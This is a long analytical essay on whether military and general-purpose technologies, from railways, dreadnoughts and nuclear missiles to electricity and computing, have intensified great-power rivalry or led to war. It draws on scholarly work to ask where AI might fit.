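Keir Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) considers technology separately from other factors, using four military developments since 1850: railways, the revolution in small arms and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that beliefs about which it favours "have little effect on the likelihood of war". He expanded the argument in a book subtitled *The Primacy of Politics over Technology*. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he treated technologies that greatly increase the mobility or firepower of land forces as the core of offence-defence theory. The usual view is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders.

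By that rule, railways should have encouraged war. They helped Prussia win quickly in 1866 and 1870, and many Europeans concluded that the next war would also be short. But by 1914, Van Evera explains, railways were helping defenders. A retreating army could tear up its track, and Russia had built its lines to a wider gauge than its neighbours, so invaders often had to advance on foot while defenders brought up reserves by train.

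Better rifles and artillery should have made war less likely, since they inflicted such heavy losses on attackers. They produced the deadlock in the trenches but did not prevent the war, which is strong evidence against the version of the theory based on the actual balance between attack and defence. Van Evera can still reply that leaders misunderstood the new guns, but Lieber rejects this. According to the publisher's summary, his book challenged common beliefs using recent work by historians of the First World War, who had drawn on newly available archives. If German leaders wanted a war for political reasons and would have fought even if they had understood the battlefield better, the cult of the offensive is a better explanation of how they fought than of why they went to war.

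Tanks fit Lieber's verdict best. They should have favoured attack, and in 1940 German armoured divisions did overrun France. But outside Germany most leaders in the 1930s expected defenders to dominate again, as they had in 1914–18. Jervis points out that Germany was dissatisfied with the existing order and so spent money and thought on ways to break a stalemate, which means its political aims came before its armoured tactics. Fearon adds that tanks gave an advantage to Germany rather than to attackers in general, because only Germany had worked out how to use them well. When NATO and the Warsaw Pact later faced each other with thousands of tanks, many analysts thought the defender had the advantage.

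British and French confidence in defence made their governments less easily alarmed than those of 1914, but it also gave them less reason to unite against Hitler, because German expansion seemed less threatening. Technology that really does favour defence could have the same effect.

No state can defend its cities against a large nuclear attack. But if both sides can retaliate after a first strike, neither can conquer the other, so Jervis treats nuclear weapons as equivalent to a great advantage for defence. As the theory implies, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Yet their rivalry continued long after both could retaliate. Van Evera thinks leaders were slow to grasp how safe they were and competed much harder than they needed to. The historian Francis Gavin, in his *Introduction* to a set of essays on Jervis's work, recalls that Jervis later argued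 that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Nuclear weapons seem to have restrained the two states from fighting without removing what divided them. That is consistent with Lieber's view of how rivalries begin, but it counts against any claim that technology has little effect on whether they end in war.

### Fearon on European wars since 1648

Fearon doubted that anyone could measure the balance between attack and defence by sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. He proposed judging it by how a period's wars were fought instead. Long wars of siege and attrition would mean that defence had the advantage, and short wars that ended in decisive battles would mean that attack did.

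Two facts favour the theory, though neither is decisive. Distance makes attack harder, and of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in a standard dataset, 59 were between countries that shared a border or were less than 150 miles apart by sea. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The second fact is that the great powers have avoided fighting each other since nuclear weapons spread among them, but wars between great powers had been getting rarer for centuries before 1945.

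Contrary to the theory, a comparison of two earlier periods shows fewer wars between great powers when attack was stronger. From 1648 to 1789, wars that involved a great power lasted more than five years on average, because improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another. From 1815 to 1913, the average was about one year. By Fearon's measure, attack was therefore much stronger in the later period. Between the two periods, the number of wars with great powers on both sides fell from 20 to 4, or from about one every seven years to one every twenty-five. The later wars were also less deadly on average.

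Fearon thinks strong offence can make leaders cautious, because it raises the chance of losing everything. Suppose a war would give a ruler an even chance of controlling a whole region or none of it. If he fears ruin more than he desires conquest, he might accept a quarter of the region rather than fight. If total victory, total defeat and a draw that leaves him half the region are instead equally likely, the average result is still half, but the gamble is safer. In Fearon's example, the ruler would then want about a third of the region to agree not to fight, which makes it harder to find a deal that satisfies both sides.

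The fate of defeated rulers fits this account. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost his throne after a war. After Napoleon, mass armies could reach an enemy's capital, and subjects expected their rulers to justify a defeat. Fearon cites research which found that, between 1815 and 1975, 44 per cent of governments that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Russia fought many wars on the edges of their empires, where defeat did not endanger the regime at home.

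Van Evera accepts the logic but says that very few policymakers ever gave the strength of attack as a reason for caution. He also disputes the history, arguing that defence was strong from 1815 to 1856 because conservative monarchs had abandoned mass armies. Fearon answers that the monarchs still knew how to raise mass armies, so a state that did so before its neighbours would have had a great advantage.

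Fearon's measure is also weak because the length of a war depends on whom the attacker chooses to fight as well as on weapons. By his figures, great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and about 74 per cent in the nineteenth century. If leaders had become more selective for some other reason, such as the diplomatic system created in 1815, wars would have been rarer and shorter whatever the technology. His comparison still rules out the claim that wars become more common whenever attack gets easier.

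### When easier attack might leave states better off

The frequency of war measures only part of the harm, because states also spend money on arms to keep the peace. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In their model, welfare follows a U-shape as attack gets easier. When defence is very strong, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, each state must arm more heavily to deter the other, until deterrence fails. Wars are worst when attackers and defenders have equal chances, because extra arms then make the most difference to who wins, so both sides commit heavy resources to the fight. If attack becomes easier still, wars become shorter and more decisive, and welfare partly recovers.

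In the simplest version of the model, a decisive war could be better than an expensive peace, as in the following example with invented numbers. Each state has resources of 1 a year and values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year, and the two share a disputed benefit worth 0.2. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit, gains 0.5 a year from the loser's territory and never needs to arm again, but bears war costs of 0.3 a year. The loser gets nothing from the following year on.

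If arms take 5 per cent of resources, lasting peace is worth 10.5 to each state and war only 7.2 on average. If arms take 50 per cent, peace is worth 6 and war averages 6.75, though the winner gets 13 and the loser only 0.5. War becomes better on average once arms take more than about 42 per cent of resources, a share that few countries have ever spent in peacetime.

Bressler and colleagues give the unification of Japan around 1600 as an example. New weapons and military organisation let three successive warlords conquer the country after more than a century of civil war, and a long peace followed. China's Warring States period ended in a similar way in 221 BCE. Van Evera uses the same Chinese history to show that international relations became more violent as conquest got easier. Both accounts can be right, since the violence came before the benefits of unity.

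The model is a weak argument for offensive weapons. Bressler and colleagues conclude that states do best when defence is very strong, and that a voluntary federation is better than conquest. They also warn that leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The benefit in the model depends on a war that is decisive and does little damage, which is hardly possible between nuclear powers.

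### Where AI might fall

To place AI on this scale, analysts would need to know whether it helps attackers more than defenders once both sides have adopted it. In cyber operations, a program that finds software flaws helps both intruders and the engineers who repair those flaws, so the advantage depends largely on who can act faster and at lower cost. What an intrusion can achieve also matters, since cutting off power for a week is very different from conquering territory. Drones can guide an advancing army or destroy its vehicles, and their effect depends partly on how much it costs to shoot them down. In intelligence, AI that detected troops gathering near a border would give defenders time to reinforce, but AI that could locate missile submarines would threaten the forces that make nuclear retaliation certain.

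Even good answers to these questions would be hard to combine. Fearon thinks it virtually impossible to judge the overall balance from weapons and doctrines alone, because several innovations usually arrive together, each may affect different pairs of states differently, and much depends on how armed forces use them. AI makes this harder because it has so many uses and could alter logistics, targeting and arms production at once. Fearon's alternative, studying the wars themselves, requires wars to have happened and would take decades to give a result.

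Rivals would also struggle to tell offensive AI from defensive AI. Engineers can change what a program does without altering any hardware that a satellite could photograph. Jervis observed that states worry more about a new railway or port if it has no commercial value, because only an army would want it. A data centre has commercial value, so a rival can learn little from its construction about whether the owner plans to use it for attack, defence or business.

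## Arms races and Cold War-style competition

Jervis's calculations describe an arms race that is already under way. For technology to intensify great-power rivalry through an arms race, a new weapon would have to start a race that politics alone would not have started, or make an existing one more hostile. For technology to lead to war this way, arms races must also make war more likely. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the usual example of both effects.

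### Britain, Germany and HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on most earlier British battleships, and its steam turbines made it the fastest battleship afloat. It made older battleships look obsolete, and Britain had more of them than any other country. Germany began building its first ships of the new type in 1907, and in 1908 its parliament approved the construction of four a year.

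In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted and could have 17 of the new dreadnought battleships by the spring of 1912. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four or six that year, and eventually ordered eight. By that spring, Germany had nine in service and Britain had 15. By August 1914 Germany had 17 and Britain had 29, including battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

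Figures published by the historian A. J. P. Taylor show what this cost, in millions of pounds a year:

| | 1900 | 1910 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British navy | 29 | 40 | 47 |
| German navy | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| German army | 34 | 41 | 88 |

German naval spending almost tripled in the decade to 1910, but Germany had decided on a large fleet before *Dreadnought* existed. A 1900 law provided for 38 battleships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its main author, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. *Dreadnought* made each ship more expensive, but it also cancelled much of Britain's lead and so gave Germany a better chance of catching up.

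Other navies also bought dreadnoughts, with different results. Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902 and no longer planned for war with the United States, so Japanese and American dreadnoughts did not alarm it much. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts in 1907, and Argentina and Chile followed at great expense, but the three countries did not then go to war with each other.

The Anglo-German naval race had also slackened before the war. In *Hew Strachan* (Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026), a US Army War College podcast interview, Strachan, a British military historian, recalls that Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, thought relations with Germany were calmer at the start of 1914 than at any time in recent years. Taylor's figures fit this account, since German naval spending barely rose after 1910 while army spending more than doubled. During the July crisis, Britain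 did not use its navy to threaten Germany, whose leaders were thinking about a war on land.

Strachan concludes that arms races are symptoms of deep political disputes and very rarely lead to war. He compares the Anglo-German race with an earlier one between Britain and France, which began around 1860 with the first armoured warships and lasted for decades. It ended when the two countries settled their colonial quarrels in North Africa and became partners.

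The naval race may still have done some harm. A large German fleet across the North Sea gave Britain a reason to stay close to France and Russia, which helped decide the sides in 1914. Britain and Germany discussed limits on shipbuilding, but the talks failed, in part, according to Strachan, because the German chancellor hoped to use them to loosen those ties.

The arms race on land, where Germany feared Russia's growing army, is a stronger candidate for one that led to war. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes the common view that this fear lay behind Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in July 1914 and its attack on France. The article itself argues that the great powers' strategies drove the race. The competition on land was mostly over soldiers and railways, not a new invention.

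### Arms races and war in the statistics

Famous arms races are a poor sample of arms races in general. Strachan points out that every European army before 1914 was hurrying to buy quick-firing field guns, but few people remember this race because factories made the guns in large numbers and no single gun was a national event. Political scientists have tried to avoid this sampling problem by counting all the disputes they can find.

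Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted curves to each state's military spending to judge whether the two sides were racing, and then checked which disputes had ended in war. The difference was enormous, but later researchers found a much smaller one:

| | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
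|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Paul Diehl rechecked the finding in 1983 and could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, which could apparently count a build-up by one state alone. Much of the evidence also came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into pairs of countries. A war with three allies on each side produces nine such pairs, so one war can look like nine confirmations. Diehl used a different measure and a different set of cases, and found a gap small enough to be due to chance.

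Susan Sample then tried several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), she found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war with every measure and list, and removing the doubtful pairs from the world wars made little difference. The figures in the table use Diehl's measure. If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear about three times in 10,000. But nearly three-quarters of the disputes during arms races ended without war, and more than half of the wars began without an arms race.

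Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), added smaller states. Mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others. The pattern disappeared among major powers after the Second World War, which matters for forecasts about the United States and China.

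All these counts begin with a dispute, so it is hard to see from them whether arms ever keep the peace. Suppose ten pairs of states arm against each other, nine avoid any confrontation out of fear, and the tenth goes to war. A study of disputes would count one arms race and one war, and miss the nine successes. Believers in deterrence could say that earlier researchers had counted only its failures. The defence website War on the Rocks has published one version of their view, that weakness tempts attackers and arms races do not cause war.

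To test this idea, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without first looking for disputes. Their sample covered "strategic rivals" from 1816 to 1993, meaning pairs of states that saw each other as threatening enemies. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and the researchers found no sign that they deterred either. This is good evidence against the general claim that arming brings peace, though arming may have done so in some cases that an average over almost two centuries doesn't show.

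### Rivalry as a common cause

States that hate and fear each other are more likely to arm and to fight, so arms races and war could be correlated even if arming did nothing to cause war.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. It has 100 pairs of bitter rivals, 50 of them in an arms race, and 30 per cent of both the racing and non-racing pairs go to war. It also has 400 pairs with ordinary relations, 20 of them in an arms race, and 5 per cent of both the racing and non-racing pairs go to war. The 70 racing pairs fight 15 + 1 = 16 wars, a rate of 23 per cent, and the other 430 fight 15 + 19 = 34, a rate of 8 per cent. Arms races seem to almost triple the risk of war, although in this example they have no effect on it. The percentages are close to those that Sample found.

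In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) had this kind of problem in mind when they asked for tests that could show whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly addressed the problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals, but some rivalries are more bitter than others, and the same rivalry can get worse. If a border dispute escalates, both governments may order more weapons and move closer to war for the same reason.

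In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined cases from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, taking into account how long each rivalry had lasted. They found that arms races raised the risk of war mainly in the later stages of long rivalries. A build-up between states without a long rivalry appears much less dangerous.

*Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) offers an explanation for why arming might itself do some harm. It argues that leaders who have learned to see strength as the answer to every threat interpret a dispute differently, and choose different policies, when both sides are arming.

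These studies mostly measure total military spending or the size of armies, so they cannot show whether a new technology set off the race. Rider argues in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* that states arm competitively when they disagree over something important and are unsure how strong or determined the other side is. A new weapon could add to that uncertainty, but it would not give them anything to disagree about. Statistics also cannot show whether two states that are both arming are arming against each other, an objection Nioutsikos raises in work on Greece and Turkey.

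### What nuclear weapons did to the Cold War

The Cold War had political origins. Between 1945 and 1947 the United States and the Soviet Union fell out over Poland, the future of Germany, Soviet troops in Iran and Soviet pressure on Turkey. In March 1947, more than two years before the first Soviet nuclear test, President Truman promised American support to governments resisting communism.

The atomic bomb did worsen the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Stalin sped up his own programme after Hiroshima, and in 1946 the two governments failed to agree on an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before inspections began, while the Americans wanted inspections first. But the Americans did not treat Britain as an enemy when it tested a bomb in 1952, so the weapon frightened them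 mainly when a state they already distrusted had it.

Missiles did more to shape the rivalry. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the type of rocket it had tested that August as an intercontinental missile. The launch suggested that the Soviet Union might soon be able to hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. In December the NATO allies agreed in principle to accept American missiles in Europe, some of which later went to Turkey. Sputnik also alarmed the American public and helped start the space race, but the US-Soviet rivalry was already ten years old.

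American fears in these years often rested on weapons that did not exist. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how intelligence analysts in 1955 forecast a Soviet force of nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. They assumed that the Soviet Union would build a bomber fleet like the American one, although it had little experience of long-range bombing. The actual force in 1960 was under 200. The "missile gap" that followed this "bomber gap" did not exist either. Some early forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers had run into the hundreds, but by September 1961 American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that there were between 10 and 25.

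As with the British scare of 1909, the mistake had consequences. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built more of its own to match them. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly because the real gap was in America's favour. The crisis that followed is the best evidence that missiles could create a danger of war as well as express hostility, because the two sides were arguing about the missiles themselves. Missile technology also helped to correct the error, since modified missiles launched the satellites that let each side count the other's weapons.

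Both governments drew back over Cuba. The rivalry never became a direct war, and the usual explanation is largely mutual deterrence, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate. That explanation fits Sample's finding that build-ups stopped leading to war among major powers after 1945. Scholars disagree more about whether deterrence should also calm competition, and Lieber is among those who doubt that nuclear weapons ended great-power politics. Avey (2023), reviewing several books by sceptics, accepts that nuclear states still compete but thinks the pressure to do so varies a good deal between them. He also thinks the fear that a small clash could escalate still discourages war.

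Fear of nuclear weapons also produced agreements. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections, so testing continued there. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. A state that feared its missiles would not get through might build many more of them, so limiting defences could slow the build-up of offensive missiles. A separate agreement that year froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries soon fitted missiles with several warheads each.

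Caitlin Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three Cold War cases to see whether new technology turns limited wars into larger ones. She found little support for the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. It more often acts as an "intervening variable", a step between a cause and its effect. For example, a government that already wants to escalate for political or strategic reasons may use a new missile to do so.

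Three cases cannot settle the matter, and Talmadge asks about wars that have already begun, not how rivalries start. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are more worried. Introducing a set of essays on newer military technologies, they argue that technologies developed since the Cold War, and their spread to more states and groups, put the stability of nuclear deterrence in doubt, partly because leaders may not behave as rationally as deterrence requires.

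### When states can agree to limit a technology

Technology may affect how hard an arms race is to stop more than whether it starts. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe offer a theory of why states have managed to limit only some dual-use technologies. Any agreement has to let each side detect cheating without giving away too many secrets. They argue that whether this is possible depends on two properties of the technology.

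*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is high for a battleship, which has heavy guns and armour, and low for a plant that enriches uranium, since the same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. When it is low, states need closer inspection to catch a cheat. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, an idea that Vaynman and Volpe borrow from economists' work on general-purpose technologies. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products. Together the two properties give four cases:

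| | Military and civilian versions look different | Military and civilian versions look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles after 1970. | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology. |
| **Many uses** | Agreement is possible with little or no inspection. Example: the battleship limits of 1922. | The "dead zone", where inspections are both necessary and unacceptable. Examples: drones, cyber weapons. |

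Long-range missiles illustrate the theory because their position in the table changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites helped the Americans tell missiles from space rockets, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to physical differences between them.

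Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses, and observers could tell scientific ones from weapons. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to prove it. The talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations, and in June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles. This contrast is the best evidence for the theory, because poor relations alone cannot explain why only one negotiation succeeded.

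Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to give 29 episodes. They count 23 as strong support for the idea and none as contradicting it. This count is somewhat generous, because they rated the technologies themselves and one of the strong cases is motor vehicles, which no agreement has limited and which governments had little reason to limit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 falls in the dead zone, though it has no means of verification and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

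They place AI in the dead zone. An inspector would need access to an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian, and AI is likely to spread through so many weapons and industries that no government would allow that access. The argument is plausible, but their 29 episodes do not test it directly because they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and AI often works that way.

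If they are right, traditional treaties would do little to restrain an "AI arms race". They suggest, as one alternative, rules for what states do with AI, since outsiders can often see an attack more easily than the program behind it. But others could then respond only after the damage is done. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep their access to large markets. If the cartel succeeded, AI would move from the dead zone to the part of the table with battleships and aircraft, where states have reached agreements but kept inspectors at a distance. But a watermark is much easier to remove than a battleship's guns, so members would still need a way to catch a state that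 hid its military systems.

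## What electricity and computing did to the balance between states

Electricity and computers mostly serve civilians, but they also changed what armed forces could do. AI resembles them more than it resembles battleships or missiles, which have little use outside war. If general-purpose technologies intensify great-power rivalry by changing the balance of power, the effect should appear in the history of both electricity and computing.

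### How electricity reached armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology affects military power more broadly and more slowly than a new weapon does. It improves many of the things an armed force does, from communications to supply. It also raises productivity across industry, so a country can make more weapons of every kind. The largest effects come late because armed forces first have to train people, reorganise units and adapt their other equipment.

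Writers at the time expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition from a distance. The real uses were less dramatic. Searchlights guarded harbours against night attacks, telephones and radio carried orders, and electrical instruments helped the new dreadnought battleships aim their heavy guns at long range. *Additional Material for "Engines of Power"*, Ding and Dafoe's appendix to their article, dates several of these steps:

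| Date | Step | Years after the dynamo |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Engineers develop the dynamo | 0 |
| 1881 | HMS *Inflexible* becomes the first warship with electric lighting | 15 |
| 1900 | Britain equips a fleet with wireless telegraphy | 34 |
| 1904 | Russian operators jam the radios of Japanese battleships | 38 |
| About 1914 | The US Navy fully adopts radio | 48 |
| 1920s | Electrification of American industry takes off | More than 50 |

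The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899, but senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram helped bring the Americans into the war.

Electricity's indirect effect through industry is harder to measure. Electric motors made mass production easier. American factories built over 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had more people than either country, and no enemy was bombing its factories, so electricity explains only part of the difference.

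### Britain, Russia and the submarine

If armed forces depend on civilian industry to use electricity well, a country with a weak electrical industry should fall behind even if its generals are keen to adopt the technology. Russia's generals paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, and Russian electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

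In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones. Its operators lacked the training to encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans could listen to its marching orders. The Russian commanders also coordinated badly, and working communications would have made coordination easier.

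Britain could draw on many more electrical engineers, but its army had to compete for them with employers at home. Ding and Dafoe searched the records of more than 8,000 appeals against conscription in Middlesex, next to London, and found 58 from men in electrical occupations, compared with 8 in chemical ones and 7 in steel. These counts are weak evidence because they do not allow for how many men in Middlesex worked in each trade. Pay in the United States is a clearer sign of the same competition. Before the war, an army electrician-sergeant there earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

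Russia was generally poorer than Britain, which could explain the whole gap. Ding and Dafoe use submarines to control for this. Submarines needed only a narrow group of specialists, so a weak industrial base should have mattered less. Russia's best submarines did match foreign ones, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer.

The control is weaker on numbers. According to the appendix, Britain had 77 diesel-electric submarines in 1913 and Russia had 16. Russia kept up in quality but not in quantity, although a smaller navy would have had fewer submarines anyway. The comparison supports the view that a general-purpose technology needs a broader industrial base than a single weapon does, but it doesn't show how much of Russia's weakness in electricity came from that need and how much came from poverty.

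Britain and Russia became allies even as the electrical gap between them widened. They had competed across Asia for most of the nineteenth century, but in 1907 they settled their disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, and in 1914 they went to war on the same side. Germany feared Russia because its army and railways were growing. If German planners had given more weight to telephones and trained engineers, they might have worried less about fighting Russia in 1917.

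### Whether commercial technology narrows the gap

Other political scientists expect general-purpose technologies to bring states closer together in strength. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that a technology's effects depend partly on how far the public sector drives it. Governments fund "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which have high start-up costs. Drezner expected general-purpose technologies to have a greater levelling effect because private firms drive them and entry costs are lower.

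Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, thought that AI might narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other countries too, because technologies with commercial uses tend to spread. Merchants wanted to ship goods quickly, so companies built dense railway networks in many countries, and no army could keep a lasting lead. Few countries have copied stealth aircraft, which have no commercial market. AI has a large commercial market, and its software is easy to copy. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less.

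He also set out conditions under which this would fail. If only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing power, AI would help the strong get stronger. The same could happen if the most useful military AI came from secret defence research. Buying a technology is also easier than reorganising an army around it. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. In both cases the strongest power lost ground to rivals that reorganised better.

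Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having a technology. Suppose the leading army uses electricity in 40 of its 50 main tasks and a weaker army uses it in 10. If the counts twenty years later are 45 and 40, the technology has narrowed the gap. If they are 50 and 15, the gap has widened, which would support Ding and Dafoe. A researcher who asked only whether each army owned a radio would find them equal in both cases. Settling the question would require such counts for several technologies and many pairs of countries, along with a measure of civilian industry chosen in advance.

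The most useful cases would be countries with strong armed forces but weak civilian industries, like the Soviet Union in the computer age. It had one of the two most powerful militaries in the world, but its civilian economy used few computers and its engineers spent years copying American designs. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that Western electronics were making conventional weapons far more destructive. American forces demonstrated this in the Gulf War of 1991. The Soviet case fits Ding and Dafoe's argument better than the levelling view, although Western export controls also slowed the Soviet Union down.

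The Soviet Union signed an arms treaty with the United States in 1987 and gave up control of its Eastern European allies in 1989, rather than attacking while it still had a chance. Economic stagnation and Mikhail Gorbachev's own convictions probably influenced these decisions more than computers did, and nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion even as it fell behind. Still, the rivalry eased while computing, a general-purpose technology, was shifting the balance of power sharply against the Soviet Union.

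### Leading sectors and diffusion

Military power also depends on the size and efficiency of the economy behind it. Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021, published as a book in 2024), compared two explanations of how new technology changes the economic ranking of great powers. In the usual explanation, based on *leading sectors*, a country overtakes its rivals by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and earning monopoly profits from them. Ding's alternative is that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries, wherever the technology was invented, and that this diffusion takes decades.

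The two explanations imply different policies. If leading sectors decide the outcome, a government should guard its best inventions and train a small scientific elite. If diffusion does, it should train a great many ordinary engineers. Ding compared the explanations in three periods:

| Case | New industries that looked decisive | Diffusion that Ding thinks mattered more | Relations between the leading states |
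|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery across many industries | Wars with France until 1815, then a long peace |
| America's and Germany's overtaking of Britain, before 1914 | Chemicals, in which Germany excelled | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, in which the United States led | Britain gave way to the United States and fought Germany |
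| Japan's challenge to the United States, 1960s–1990s | Consumer electronics and chips, in which Japan excelled | Computers across the economy, in which the United States led | Trade disputes inside an alliance |

In each case the country that gained most trained large numbers of people in the relevant skills. British mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and American universities later produced computer scientists. Germany had outstanding chemists, but this did not give it the most productive economy. Japan led in making many electronic goods, yet between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person.

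The second case is the most informative about rivalry. Germany and the United States rose at the same time and had access to much the same technology. By Ding's account the United States gained more from it, but Britain fought Germany, which had a fleet across the North Sea and wanted to change the order in Europe. The first case also gives little support to the claim that transformative technologies intensify rivalry. Britain's wars with France ended before steam and machinery had added much to British productivity, and great powers fought each other less often in the century when most of the gains arrived.

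Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found its diffusion argument persuasive, but raised several objections. Drezner complained that the argument works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. The case studies partly support this objection, since the technology that matters most is iron rather than steam in Ding's first case, and machine tools rather than electricity in the second. A researcher has an easier task if they can choose the technology after seeing who won. Ding replied that patent records can help identify general-purpose technologies early, because inventors in many fields begin to mention them.

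David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan failed to catch up because it had far fewer people and put off economic reforms. He thinks China, with four times the American population, has a much better chance. Ding answered that population is a poor measure of power. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan's economy was 71 per cent the size of America's, and its output per person was about 85 per cent of the American level. China's economy is now around 65 per cent the size of America's, and it is much further behind in efficiency than Japan was.

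Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether the diffusion of technology might result from a state's ambitions instead of causing them. They point out that the United States for decades accepted the spread of its technology to China. A government that expects diffusion to strengthen a rival may try to stop it, depending on how it sees that rival.

### The chip dispute between the United States and Japan

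The United States and Japan competed fiercely over technology in the 1980s. Both governments regarded semiconductors as vital to their economies, and the Pentagon needed them for its weapons. Japanese firms had taken most of the world market for memory chips by the middle of the decade, and Intel stopped making its main type of memory chip in 1985. American producers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost.

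In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement in which Japan promised to stop the low-priced chip sales. A side letter mentioned an expectation that foreign firms would win a fifth of the Japanese chip market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not honouring the agreement and imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese goods. A month earlier Japan's Fujitsu had dropped a plan to buy Fairchild, a pioneering American chip maker, after members of Reagan's cabinet objected, partly on security grounds. The Pentagon also began to fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chip firms.

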